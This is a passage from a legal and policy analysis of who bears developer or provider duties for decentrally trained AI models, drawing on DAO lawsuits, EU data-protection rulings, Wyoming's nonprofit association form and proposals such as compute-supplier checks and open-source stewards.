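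The argument is strongest when applied to the legal duties. A provider must keep documentation current and may have to withdraw the model, and a frontier developer must report incidents. If nobody can do these things for Tern, calling somebody its developer creates duties that no one can meet. On this view, "developing" a model means having continuing control over it, and Tern has no developer because nobody has that control.

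The person who launched Tern still chose its size and data and started the run. The tool's author did not make those choices. In California and New York, a person who "initiated the training" of a model can be its developer, and those words don't require the person to stay involved. A launcher who planned a large enough run probably meets the computing condition too, since the machines follow the launcher's instructions even when nobody can issue new ones.

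The launcher fits the EU definition of a provider less well, because a provider must also place the model on the market under its own name. A launcher who programs the network to open to the public after training has arguably arranged the model's supply in advance. But if someone else later opens the network to users, the launcher may have developed Tern without becoming its provider.

Lack of control is a weak defense for someone who chose to give it up. Otherwise, a company could escape its duties by destroying its own keys. The person who launched the run could still publish a training summary, because they picked the data, but could not obey an order to withdraw the model. On this argument, the launcher is responsible, but not every duty can be enforced.

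It is easier to argue that a run directed by software has a developer when someone keeps a key to the program. Whoever can upgrade the program can change the run, and whoever decides on the release can stop it. The dispute over control of Bittensor showed that official descriptions of a network may not reveal who these people are.

### A run with no human choice left

The reply would fail only if no person made a significant choice at any stage.

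| Choice | Consilience | Pluralis-8B | A run that would defeat the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch and settings | Nous | Pluralis | a program starts the run and picks the settings |
| Admission | Nous, by whitelist | Pluralis | an automatic test that no one can override |
| Ending or changing the run | Nous ended it | Pluralis | nobody holds a key |
| Release | Nous planned it | Pluralis could decide | automatic, with no company in between |
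| Name | Nous | Pluralis | none, or one that a program generated |

Someone who launches a run anonymously is still its developer, but the regulator would need evidence of who they are. Voting would not leave the run without a developer either, because members who vote on the data or the release make those choices together. If an AI agent picked the settings, whoever told it to train a model would be the obvious candidate for developer.

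Someone also wrote the program that starts the runs. If it starts training one particular model a week after the program is published, the programmer has in effect started that run with a delay. The programmer's connection to the models is much weaker if the program starts hundreds of runs over several years, with settings the programmer could not have predicted.

Even then, the contributors could count as a group. New York's definition covers people "acting in concert", which fits contributors who know what they are building. They would avoid this only if their machines were automatically rented to whichever program paid most, without the owners knowing what the machines were training. The owners would then be in the same position as a cloud company.

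Such a run would also need a lot of money to reach the American threshold, and whoever paid that money into the contract for a particular model would arguably be having the model developed. The program could do without a funder only if it had already earned the money itself, for example by selling access to earlier models.

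## How courts have treated groups that said no one was in charge

Cryptocurrency projects have already defended lawsuits by arguing that a program ran itself and that nobody around it was responsible. These projects were built with public ledgers, smart contracts and tokens, as Bittensor and Psyche are. American judges have mostly let the lawsuits go ahead, but they have rarely decided who belonged to the group, because nearly all the rulings came early in a case. The closest European rulings concern personal data, and some hold organizations responsible for data they never saw.

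### Groups that run a program by vote

A decentralized autonomous organization (DAO) is a group whose members hold tokens and vote on how to run a shared program, often without forming a company. In *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* (S.D. Cal. 2023), the judge explains that token holders can propose actions, such as hiring people or changing the group's policies, and that the DAO adopts any proposal with enough votes. A training project could use the same arrangement to choose its data, coordinator or release date.

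American law can assign a legal category to people who act together without founding a legal entity. Under California law, an unincorporated association is a group of people who join by mutual consent for a common lawful purpose, whether or not they seek profit. A general partnership is narrower and arises when two or more persons carry on a business for profit as co-owners, even if they signed nothing and never intended to become partners.

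Whether a group is a general partnership or a non-profit association matters to its members. General partners are normally each liable for all of the partnership's debts, while members of a non-profit association in California are not liable for its debts merely because they belong to it.

### Ooki DAO, a defendant that never appeared

bZeroX ran a program on which people used borrowed money to bet on cryptocurrency prices. The company held keys that let it change the code, suspend trading and move the funds. In August 2021 it passed control to a DAO, later renamed Ooki DAO, which kept running the service and collecting fees. Kyle Kistner, one of the founders, had explained on a public call that if regulators asked the founders to comply, there would be "nothing we can really do because we've given it all to the community".

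In September 2022 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator, settled with the company and its founders and sued the DAO. According to Skadden's *CFTC Settles Claims* (2022), the CFTC's complaint counted token holders as members only if they had voted.

Ooki DAO had no office where the CFTC could deliver the legal papers, so the agency posted them in the help chat box and discussion forum on the DAO's website. Morgan Lewis' *Court OKs CFTC's Service of Process Through Online Forum, Chat Box* (2022) reports that a federal court in San Francisco accepted this. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Court Rules Digital Asset DAOs Can Be Sued by the CFTC* (2023) lists four outside parties that objected, including the investment firms Paradigm and Andreessen Horowitz. According to Proskauer's *From Code to Consequence*, one of their arguments was that Ooki DAO was a technology,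 not an entity. Judge William Orrick disagreed in December 2022, finding that the CFTC had adequately described an unincorporated association, whose token holders controlled the keys to the program.

In *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Ooki DAO*, nobody appeared for the DAO, perhaps because anyone who did would have identified themselves as a member. Judge William Orrick of the Northern District of California therefore ruled by default in June 2023. He imposed a penalty of $643,542 (three violations at $214,514 each), banned further violations and ordered the DAO's website shut down.

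A default judgment is weak evidence of how a court would rule in a contested case. The judge assumed that the CFTC's factual claims were true, and he declined to adopt the findings of fact that the agency had drafted. Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case* notes that such judgments have limited weight as precedent. Because the DAO was the only defendant, the judgment did not order any individual token holder to pay.

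The reasoning could still apply to AI law. The commodities statute applies to any "person" and lists associations among persons. New York's RAISE Act also lists associations, along with any "group of persons acting in concert", so an unincorporated training project might be a person in New York on the same grounds as Ooki DAO. California's SB 53 has no such list, so the ruling is less useful there. In either state, the association would still have to meet the rest of the definition of a frontier developer.

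### Token holders as partners

*Sarcuni* concerns the same DAO under its earlier name. In November 2021 one of its developers opened an infected document sent by email. The attacker obtained a key from the developer's computer and took about $55 million of users' cryptocurrency. Nineteen users, who had together lost $1.7 million, sued for negligence and argued that all the token holders were partners.

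The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true and asks only whether they could support the claim. The Southern District of California held in March 2023 that they could, because token holders could propose and vote on actions, including distributing the treasury among themselves. The defendants objected that this would expose every holder to unlimited personal liability, which they called a radical expansion of partnership law. The judge was not persuaded, because the founders had chosen not to register the DAO as an entity with limited liability.

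The court dismissed the claims against two companies: bZeroX, which had dissolved before the theft, and Leveragebox, which was operating one of the DAO's two trading products at the time. The complaint did not allege that either company had held tokens, helped to manage the DAO or shared its profits. Leveragebox's dismissal shows that a company can do essential work for a group without being a partner in it.

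In *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2024), Judge Vince Chhabria of the Northern District of California took a narrower view of who might be a partner. Lido pools its users' cryptocurrency to earn rewards and keeps 5% of those rewards. Andrew Samuels had bought about 132 of Lido's tokens on an exchange and sold them at a loss. He claimed that Lido should have registered the tokens as securities. Two of Lido's founders lived in remote places and the third could not be located, so Samuels also sued four large investors.

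A company called Dolphin appeared in the case to argue that Lido was only autonomous software. It said that anyone could copy the code and start another Lido, and that software cannot have employees. Judge Chhabria answered that the complaint described an entity run by people, with a treasury, votes and more than 70 staff. Samuels was suing whoever operated one particular deployment of the code, so it did not matter that others could deploy it too.

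Chhabria accepted that three of the investors could plausibly be partners. Paradigm had reportedly guided Lido's development, Andreessen Horowitz had announced that it would take part in governance, and Dragonfly had used its votes to sell itself more tokens. Lido had publicly called the fourth investor, Robot Ventures, a key "strategic partner", but Chhabria dismissed it from the case because the complaint showed only that it had bought an unknown number of tokens and that one of its founders had praised the project.

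The three cases describe membership differently.

| Case | Type of group | Who belongs to it | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CFTC v. Ooki DAO* | unincorporated association | token holders who have voted, according to the CFTC | default judgment |
| *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* | general partnership | anyone who holds a token | motion to dismiss |
| *Samuels v. Lido DAO* | general partnership | holders able to take a meaningful part in governance, according to Samuels | motion to dismiss |

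Suppose 1,000 people hold tokens in a project that trains a model. Only 120 of them have ever voted, and the founder and four investment funds own most of the tokens. The group would have 120 members under the CFTC's approach, 1,000 under the test in *Sarcuni*, and perhaps five under Samuels's theory. Holders could avoid membership under the CFTC's approach by never voting, while the *Sarcuni* test would include someone who bought a single token and forgot about it. Samuels's theory is fairer to small holders, but nobody can say in advance how many tokens would make someone a member. Chhabria left open whether the partnership would prove narrower or broader after the parties exchanged evidence.

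### Rulings since 2024

Later decisions have let these claims proceed without resolving them. A lawsuit over another project, Compound DAO, survived a motion to dismiss in 2023. One of the project's investors then tried to move the dispute to private arbitration. In *Houghton v. Polychain Alchemy* (2025), the Ninth Circuit refused, partly because the investor had already spent twenty months litigating. The decision is unpublished, so it does not bind other courts, and it does not address whether the investors were partners. *Key Crypto Class Action Trends And Rulings In 2025* (Donoho, 2025) reports a similar refusal in the Lido case in September 2025.

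The people who wrote the code fared better in *Risley v. Universal Navigation*, which Donoho also describes. In February 2025, a federal appeals court in New York found that merely developing the automated code through which others traded did not plausibly make the operator of a decentralized exchange a seller of the tokens. People who write training software could cite the case to argue that writing a tool differs from doing what others do with it. But the court was interpreting securities law, and a person can train a model without selling anything.

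In May 2026 another New York court issued an order directly against a DAO. Unchained reports that the order barred Arbitrum DAO from moving about $71 million in cryptocurrency, which the DAO's Security Council had frozen after an attack on a different project. Families with unpaid judgments against North Korea claimed the money because investigators had blamed North Korean hackers for the attack. Their lawyer served the order through the DAO's forum, where Gerstein's post under *[Constitutional] AIP* reproduces a notice addressed "To: Arbitrum DAO". The court later let token holders vote on releasing the funds, according to The Defiant's *Court Greenlights Arbitrum DAO Vote to Move $71M in Recovered Kelp ETH*, but it did not resolve the central dispute.

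The Arbitrum DAO decides by token vote, yet it had a council that could freeze $71 million. A training network that describes itself as leaderless may have a similar body for emergencies, and a regulator might look there for someone in charge.

As of December 2026, no American appeals court appeared to have decided whether token holders are general partners.

### What a partner can owe

Partnership matters because partners are jointly and severally liable, which means a creditor can collect the whole debt from any one of them. Suppose 300 people run a training project as partners and a court orders the partnership to pay $10 million. The creditor normally has to try the partnership's own assets first, but a volunteer project may have none. In that case, the creditor can demand the full $10 million from a single partner who is able to pay.

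A partner who pays the whole debt can ask the others to pay their shares. A $10 million debt divided equally among 300 partners comes to about $33,000 each, but if only ten can be found, it comes to $1 million each. The contributors who used their real names, or who own something worth seizing, are therefore the most exposed. In the Lido case, Samuels pursued four investment firms when the founders were out of reach.

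A partner may not be liable for what the partnership did before the partner joined. In a project like Pluralis-8B, where machines came and went throughout the run, a court would have to compare the dates each person took part with the date of the harmful act. A public ledger could help. The Northern District of California also noted that partners can limit their liability by agreement or by choosing a different legal form. Goldman's *Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Treated as General Partnership for Liability Purposes* likewise presents proper incorporation as the solution.

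An AI statute sets out what a developer must do, and if the developer is a partnership, partnership law determines who pays for a violation. If a partnership counted as a large frontier developer under SB 53 and failed to publish its safety framework, the partnership would owe the penalty and any partner might have to pay it.

### Partners and suppliers in a training run

Courts look for three signs of a partnership: a right to take part in management, a share of profits and losses, and contributions of money, property or work. Compute contributors clearly show the third sign, but so does every supplier. California courts treat the right to take part in management as nearly essential. A share of the profits normally creates a presumption of partnership, unless it is pay for services.

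| Participant | Part in management | Share of profits | Closest to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company that rents servers to a contributor | none | none, it charges a price | supplier |
| INTELLECT-1 contributor that lent machines | none | none | supplier or donor |
| Covenant-72B contributor | none | tokens in return for accepted work | supplier |
| BigScience volunteer | some, through working groups | none | member of a non-profit association |
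| Large token holder who can replace the coordinator | yes | probably, through the tokens | partner |
| Contributor who co-owns a model, votes on its release and shares its income | yes | yes | partner |

The tokens a Covenant-72B contributor earned look like payment for services. The contributor's position could change if they kept the tokens and used them to influence the project. At the time of the training run, token holders had no formal vote on who ran the project, so most of them resembled Robot Ventures more than Paradigm. Bittensor's later Conviction upgrade may bring large holders closer to being partners.

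A project that is not run as a business for profit cannot be a general partnership, even if its members make every decision together. This rule protects BigScience's volunteers better than their small individual roles do. The protection would weaken if a group began to sell access to its model and share the income.

Contributors to Protocol Learning could become partners if Pluralis carries out its plan for them to own models collectively, but for now the company makes the decisions. People who only invest in such a corporation become shareholders rather than partners.

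Tern, the hypothetical network whose owners each hold one stage of a model, is a harder case. The owners look like co-owners of a business because they share an income and each supplies a necessary part. But if the launcher has destroyed every key, none of them can manage anything. A group that has really given up control may therefore have a better defense than a DAO whose members vote every week. A plaintiff could reply that the owners agreed to this structure when they joined, and that they still decide together whether the business continues, because each chooses whether to keep a machine running. No court has had to choose between these arguments.

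### Controllers in European data-protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) puts most of its duties on the "controller", whoever decides why and how to use personal data. Its list of who can be a controller, from natural persons to any "other body", is the same as the list in the AI Act's definition of a provider. A court deciding who is the provider of a collaborative model might therefore look at how the EU's Court of Justice has identified controllers when several parties shared the work.

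The EU Court of Justice decided *Jehovan todistajat* (C-25/17) in 2018 under an earlier law with a similar definition of "controller". Jehovah's Witnesses in Finland had taken notes about people they visited while preaching from door to door, including their names, addresses and religious beliefs. The religious community said that it did not require the notes and never saw them. The court held that the community could be a controller jointly with the preachers because it organized, coordinated and encouraged the preaching. This did not require access to the notes or proof of written instructions about them. The court added that joint responsibility need not be equal.

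By the same reasoning, a coordinator could not avoid responsibility for a model just because contributors held the weights in pieces it could not read.

*IAB Europe* (C-604/22, 2024) is closer to a training run that anyone can join. IAB Europe, a trade association for online advertising, wrote a framework that websites and advertisers use to record whether visitors agree to the use of their data. It could suspend participants that did not follow its technical rules. The court held that such an association is a joint controller of these records if it influences the processing for its own purposes and helps to determine how the participants carry it out. Again, the association did not need direct access to the data. But it was not automatically responsible for what the participants did with the data afterward, such as choosing which advertisements to show.

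Covenant AI's scoring software resembles these binding rules, since it determined whose updates entered the model and who was paid. A programmer who publishes a training tool that anyone may alter has less influence over others, and so has a better claim not to be responsible. The limit on later uses would also help coordinators, because setting the rules for a training run would not make them responsible for every version that strangers later build from the weights.

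The third case (C-683/21), decided in December 2023, concerned an app for monitoring people exposed to COVID-19. Lithuania's national public health center asked a company to create the app in 2020 and told it which questions to include. The center never bought the app because it lacked the money, but the company made it public. The privacy policy named both the center and the company as controllers.

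The court held that an organization that commissions an app and helps decide why and how it will use personal data can be a controller, even if it handles no data itself and never approves the app's release. It can avoid this by expressly objecting before the app becomes public. The privacy policy's mention of the center counted only if the center had agreed to it, openly or tacitly. The center and the company could be joint controllers without a formal agreement.

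In the Kestrel example, the university commissioned the model and the foundation released it. If a court followed the Lithuanian ruling, the university could not use the lack of a contract with the foundation as a defence. It would have had to object before the upload. The ruling also suggests that a consortium cannot make a member responsible just by naming it on a form. Apertus differs because the Swiss National AI Institute entered its own name.

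### Where the comparison with data law breaks down

The GDPR defines a controller as someone who makes the decisions "alone or jointly with others". It requires joint controllers to agree on who will perform which duties. Someone who suffers harm can claim full compensation from any controller that is responsible for it, and the controllers can then divide the cost among themselves, much as partners do. The AI Act's definition of a provider has no reference to acting jointly, and the act has no procedure for dividing one provider's duties among several parties.

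The GDPR provides for joint responsibility, but the EU's legislators did not include similar rules in the AI Act, which suggests that they expected each model to have one provider. However, they did not rule out several providers, and a narrow reading could leave a model with none. The Court of Justice has interpreted "controller" in data protection law broadly to protect people's rights. It might interpret "provider" broadly too, because the AI Act also aims to protect fundamental rights.

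Even on a broad reading of the definition, a provider must place a model on the market under its own name or trademark, whereas a controller only has to take part in deciding why and how to use the data. The three rulings are therefore most useful for deciding who "developed" a model or had it developed, and less useful when one party directed the training and another released the model.

The cases also leave the meaning of "other body" unclear. They involved a religious community, a trade association and a public health center, which are all established organizations, so the court did not have to decide whether an informal group like BigScience could be a controller. None of the cases involved an AI model.

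Data protection law can also apply to a training run directly, because text from the internet usually contains personal data. Whoever chose the text and the purpose of the training would probably be a controller. A contributor whose machine only processed the batches it received would look more like a "processor", the GDPR's term for someone who handles data on a controller's behalf and has fewer duties. Teutonic's contributors chose their own training data, so they would find it harder to argue that they were only processors.

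## Proposals for assigning duties where no developer is clear

Courts usually decide who belonged to a group after something has gone wrong. AI laws require a developer to keep documents and watch for incidents long before that, so the members of a project need to know in advance who has these duties. Lawmakers and researchers have suggested several ways to assign them, though mostly with other problems in mind. Some of these proposals would need new laws, while others need only an agreement among the members.

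### Naming a responsible party in advance

Project members can agree that one of them will release the model, and can give that member the information and authority it needs to meet a developer's duties. Because duties under the EU AI Act depend on what each party did, the agreement has to govern the members' conduct as well as name a provider.

In the Kestrel example, a university started the project, a software company ran the training, and a foundation owned the name and released the model. Suppose the three had agreed at the start that the university would be the provider. Their agreement would need clauses like these:

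| Question | What the partners agree | Problem it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Who publishes? | Only the university releases weights, including unfinished versions, and it does so under its own name. The foundation lets it use the Kestrel trademark. | One partner has the model developed and another releases it |
| Who documents? | Everyone who supplies data or computing power sends the university a record of it. The university writes the documents. | The provider cannot describe data it never saw |
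| Who counts the computation? | The software company keeps a running total, and the university can pause the run. | The model passes a legal threshold before anyone notices |
| Who reports incidents? | Anyone who learns of a serious incident tells a named person at the university within 24 hours. That person informs the authorities. | A reporting deadline passes before the university hears of the incident |
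| Who pays? | The partners put money into a reserve in agreed shares. | One partner pays for another's mistake |
| Who succeeds? | If the university leaves, the foundation receives the records, the repository account and the reserve. | The model stays online but nobody can correct its documents |

The publication clause matters most in the EU, while the power to direct the training matters more in California and New York. The succession clause keeps the documents current, but it might not release the university from its duties.

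An agreement binds only those who accept it. The 200 volunteers could accept terms before their machines connect, but the partners could hardly enforce those terms against someone who joined under a false name and then leaked the weights.

The partners might also name their poorest member as the provider to leave a regulator little to collect. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the vetoed bill known as SB 1047, would have let a court hold affiliated companies jointly liable if they had purposely and unreasonably arranged their corporate structure to avoid liability and the arrangement would have frustrated recovery. That rule would not have covered Kestrel's partners, because they are independent companies rather than affiliates.

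### Wyoming's form for decentralized groups

A large group may prefer to become a legal entity itself. BigScience decided against this partly because it would have taken too long. The *Wyoming Decentralized Unincorporated Nonprofit Association Act* (2024) created a legal form that needs little paperwork. At least 100 members must join by mutual consent for a common non-profit purpose and choose to use the form. Their agreement need not be in writing, and smart contracts can be part of the group's rules.

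The association can own property, sign contracts and appear in court under its own name. Members are not liable for its debts or for judgments against it merely because they are members. This would remove much of the risk that volunteers face under partnership law.

Cryptocurrency businesses wanted the law for their own networks. The Crypto Council for Innovation's *CCI Support Letter WY SF 50* (2024) backed the bill as suitable for blockchain networks and smart contracts. On the website of Andreessen Horowitz's crypto fund, Miles Jennings and David Kerr argue that the form lets DAOs open bank accounts, pay taxes and receive legal papers while protecting their members' privacy. Their argument also appears in the P2P Foundation's *Decentralized Unincorporated Nonprofit Association Act*. Andreessen Horowitz has an interest in limiting members' liability because it was one of the investors that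 Samuels sued as a partner in Lido.

The association's members are people who may help choose its administrators or develop its policies, so people who only lend machines do not count toward the 100. BigScience, which had 365 traceable contributors and made decisions by consensus, could probably have qualified, but Covenant-72B's contributors had no such say in decisions. The association may pay reasonable compensation for services, which could include computing, but it may not distribute profits. Pluralis's plan for contributors to own models collectively would therefore be difficult to carry out if they expected a share of the income.

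The form also does not guarantee that a regulator can reach anyone. The association can pay a $5 filing fee to appoint an agent to receive legal papers, but it isn't required to have an agent, an administrator or a list of members. If a plaintiff can find neither an agent nor an administrator, the papers may go to any member. The Wyoming Legislature's *Enrolled Act No. 21, Senate* (2026) clarified, effective July 2026, that an administrator need not be a member, so a group could, but need not, hire a professional to handle its duties. An AI law could require such an association to appoint both an agent and an administrator before accepting it as a model's developer.

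The protection may also not extend to fines under AI laws. The Wyoming act treats the association as separate from its members in contract and tort (civil wrongs such as negligence), and such a fine is neither. The rule on judgments might still protect members in an American court, but the European Commission might not follow Wyoming law on who owes an EU fine.

### Making the server operator responsible

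If the members have made no agreement, the law could place the duties on whoever runs the central server. Woisetschläger, Mertel and colleagues (2024) argue for this in *Federated Learning and AI Regulation in the European Union*. Federated learning is a method for training on data that cannot leave its owners. A server sends the current model to participants, called clients. Each client trains it on its own data and returns only the changes, which the server combines. This resembles DiLoCo, except that the clients usually supply private data as well as computing power.

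On this analysis, the server operator and the clients could both be providers, because the operator controls the model and the clients control the data. Woisetschläger and colleagues point out that the AI Act, unlike the GDPR, has no "joint providership". They conclude that "provider" should mean only the server operator, since the Act covers the design of the whole system and calls for one central party.

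This solution makes the operator responsible for data it cannot inspect. A hospital might train on mislabeled records, for example, and the operator would see only the resulting changes to the model. To reduce this problem, Woisetschläger and colleagues propose binding terms that would oblige clients to report what they did, and technical checks that would let the operator verify some of it without seeing the data. Clients can already check each other's updates for signs of sabotage, but extending such checks to the data without exposing it is an open problem.

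How much the clients can do depends on who they are. If the clients are thousands of phones, each holding a little data and taking part briefly, the operator has to carry all the responsibility and should leave them as little freedom as possible. A few hospitals, which already keep careful records, could take on part of the work. Stricter instructions also make the operator look more like a controller under data protection law, and the clients more like processors.

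For INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B, the proposal would confirm the likely result under current law, since the company that directed the training also released the model. The operator's duties would also be easier to meet than in federated learning, because it chose the training data. They would be harder to meet for Teutonic, whose contributors chose their own data.

The rule works poorly when the operator is a contractor. Kestrel's software company, for example, would be responsible for a model it did not commission or release. Psyche has no conventional central server, so the closest equivalent to an operator is whoever can change the program that directs its runs.

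### Duties for compute suppliers

SB 1047 would have put some duties on the owners of large computing facilities, in addition to those on developers. It defined a computing cluster as a set of machines that:

- data center networking of more than 100 gigabits per second connects, directly or through other machines in the set;
- can in theory perform at least 10^20 operations per second;
- can be used to train AI.

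A cluster of the minimum size, running at its theoretical maximum, would reach the frontier threshold in less than two weeks:

10^26 operations / 10^20 operations per second = 10^6 seconds ≈ 12 days

In practice, training proceeds at well below the maximum speed, so it would realistically take a month or more. The definition therefore covered facilities that could train a frontier model on their own in a reasonable time.

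The operator's duties began when a customer used enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill, which normally meant more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. The operator had to have written procedures for recording the customer's identity, means of payment and business purpose, and for assessing whether the customer meant to train such a model. It also had to keep appropriate records for seven years and be able to shut down the customer's computers promptly. The California Assembly called these "know your customer" requirements, a term from banking. Penalties were capped at $50,000 for a first violation, $100,000 for later ones and $10 million for related violations.

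These duties suit a data center operator because it has a contract with its customer, receives payment from a traceable source, employs staff who can keep records, and can cut off a large part of a run at once. None of this is true of a home contributor. If 300 volunteers each had to check the coordinator's identity, they would all collect the same information. Each could switch off only their own machine, and the run would continue without it.

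The bill's definition of a cluster excluded home contributors anyway. A home connection that uploads at 60 megabits per second has less than 1/1,600 of the networking speed the bill required, so volunteers' machines would not have formed a single cluster, however many there were. Midway through its training run, the Pluralis-8B network had about 1/2,500 of the required computing power, based on the capacity its makers reported.

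For the same reason, the bill would have missed the hypothetical frontier run with 300 contributors. Even the largest contributor supplied only a tenth of the amount that triggered the customer checks. If it had rented its machines from a cloud company, it would have looked like an ordinary customer. Lowering the threshold would catch more of these runs, but also many customers doing something else. Transformer describes another option, in which cloud companies would share information through a government program so that someone could add up the contributions.

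A compute supplier knows too little about the model to document it, so its records are mainly useful for finding the person who can.

SB 1047 also defined "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert", the phrase that New York later used in the RAISE Act. SB 53 has no such definition. One could argue that SB 53 excludes informal groups because the California Legislature knew the phrase and left it out, but silence in a later law is weak evidence of what legislators intended.

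### A lighter role for organizations that support open projects

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) addresses a similar problem with volunteer software projects by creating a role with limited duties, the "open-source software steward". A steward is a legal person, other than the manufacturer, that systematically supports the development of particular open-source products over time and ensures their viability. The products must be intended for commercial activities, such as use inside a product that another company sells.

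A steward must have a documented cybersecurity policy that encourages secure development and proper handling of vulnerabilities. It must cooperate with the authorities and give them the policy on request. To the extent that it is involved in the development, it must also report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. It must report severe incidents that affect the systems it provides for that work. The act's reporting rules began to apply on 11 September 2026, and most of its other rules, including the policy requirement, apply from 11 December 2027. Authorities cannot fine a steward for any violation of the act.

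The Cyber Resilience Act does not cover people who contribute code to open-source products that are not under their responsibility. Under guidance that the European Commission adopted in July 2026, responsibility lies with those who publish the software and have primary control over its development, releases and distribution, according to a summary by the law firm Orrick, *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). The guidance is not binding, but its test is more useful than the one in the AI Act guidelines, which leave the word "coordinator" undefined.

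| Participant | Position under the Cyber Resilience Act | Closest equivalent in AI training |
|---|---|---|
| Company that sells open-source software under its own name | manufacturer, with full duties | company that sells access to a model |
| Organization that supports a free project over the long term | steward, with limited duties and no fines | EleutherAI's institute |
| Individual who publishes software for free | outside the act | individual who uploads a free model |
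| Contributor who doesn't control releases or governance | outside the act | compute contributor |
| Repository host | not a distributor merely because it hosts the software | Hugging Face as a host |

The third column is only an analogy, because the act regulates software and hardware products, and it is unclear whether a file of weights counts as software. Orrick notes that the Commission may issue guidance on how the act interacts with the AI Act.

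A "model steward" under a future AI law could provide a contact address, keep the training summary current and pass on reports of serious incidents. Hugging Face might accept that role for BLOOM more readily than the full provider role, because a steward would not risk a fine. Individual volunteers would know that they had no duties.

The steward role would not fill every gap. OSADL's *What are “Open Source Stewards” in the scope of the CRA?* points out that no individual can be a steward. An informal group could not be one either, so a project without an organization behind it would have no steward. Organizations might also stop supporting projects if support brought legal duties. The role is still unsettled even for software, and Rybczynska's *Understanding Open Source Stewards and the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025) reports many questions about what stewards are responsible for.

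Light duties are also easier to justify for software than for AI models because another party often has heavier ones. A manufacturer that builds an open-source component into its product has to examine the component with due care and deal with vulnerabilities in the whole product. By contrast, the AI Act doesn't generally make a company that builds a chatbot on someone else's model responsible for the model's documentation. Reducing the duties of a model's makers without adding any for the companies that use it would therefore leave less protection overall. For models in the systemic-risk class, a role without fines would be hard to defend.

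### Sharing duties along the supply chain

In *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, a paper for the think tank CERRE, Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) propose spreading some duties more widely. CERRE's members include regulators, technology companies and universities. In their view, the AI Act is designed for a simple chain in which one company makes a model, another builds a product on it, and a third uses the product. In practice, companies combine several models, build on each other's outputs and distribute models through large hosting platforms, which the Act barely covers.

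One proposal would keep a single lead party before release, because several parties would otherwise repeat the same compliance work. After release, everyone in the chain would have to share the information that others need to meet their obligations and deal with incidents. The AI Office could provide guidance and templates, and a way to resolve disputes might help. Industry would set up wider systems for sharing incident reports, with protection for trade secrets.

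The proposal would address a gap that affects most collaborative models. Meyers and colleagues note that, for models below the systemic-risk class, the Act does not require the provider and the companies using the model to tell each other about serious incidents. Under the proposal, if a company found that its chatbot, built on Covenant-72B, gave dangerous medical advice, it would tell Covenant AI, which would share what it knew about the training data. Hugging Face could alert other users of the model. They would not first have to agree on who was at fault.

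The proposal helps less before release, when the main difficulty is choosing the lead party. Meyers and colleagues focus mainly on companies at different points in the chain, not on many people building one model together. A duty to share information also achieves little if a contributor kept no records or can't be identified. If the law made everyone partly responsible without naming a lead, each participant could wait for another to act.

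Amazon and Microsoft, which both run large cloud businesses, supported or contributed to the paper, although its authors say the views are their own. Such companies might prefer flexible principles to fixed duties, but the proposal would also place more responsibility on intermediaries like them.

### How soon the gap will matter

Writers on AI policy disagree about whether decentralized training calls for new rules soon. Dean Ball argues in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, written after the veto of SB 1047, that people can see how to avoid customer checks when the checks are based on a computing threshold. A developer could split a training run among three or four data centers, or perhaps many more, and stay below the threshold at each one. Ball expects progress in this kind of training because nearly everyone in AI would benefit from it, including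 Chinese developers who face American export controls.

Ball considered training frontier models on a network of home computers, like Folding@home, an unlikely extreme. He was also unsure whether training would work across data centers with different owners or across different kinds of chips. Since then, INTELLECT-1 has been trained on machines from many suppliers and Pluralis-8B on mostly consumer hardware, both at a small scale.

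The compute researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz told Transformer that such fears are overstated, because few companies own enough computers for a frontier run. Cloud companies can see how much computing power their customers use and how much data moves between machines. A secret network would be difficult to build, since each site would still be large and laying fiber-optic cables between sites would require visible construction. Ege Erdil of Epoch AI added that the ordinary internet is too slow and unreliable for frontier training.

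Ball's argument is strong against customer checks but weaker against the laws that define developers. Those laws count a model's total training computation, so splitting a run does not reduce the amount that counts. Splitting could still help a developer escape them if a court counted only the computers each person owned. It could also make the run harder to detect, which matters if the developer does not report it voluntarily.

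Kryś and colleagues take a position between the two. They expect decentralized training to make runs harder to detect and shut down, and easier to split into parts that fall below a threshold. But they think export controls on chips will remain effective, and they see benefits in training on private data and spreading control of AI among more people.

Reinforcement learning could shorten the timetable because the machines need to exchange updates less often. Transformer raised this possibility, and Erdil stressed how uncertain it was. INTELLECT-2 has since used reinforcement learning on contributed machines, but only on a small scale.

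Most of this debate concerns frontier models, where Heim and Pilz currently have the better argument. But the EU's basic duties begin at a much lower level, which Covenant-72B has already passed. A European group planning a model of that size therefore has reason to decide now who the provider will be, even if no decentralized run comes near the frontier for years.
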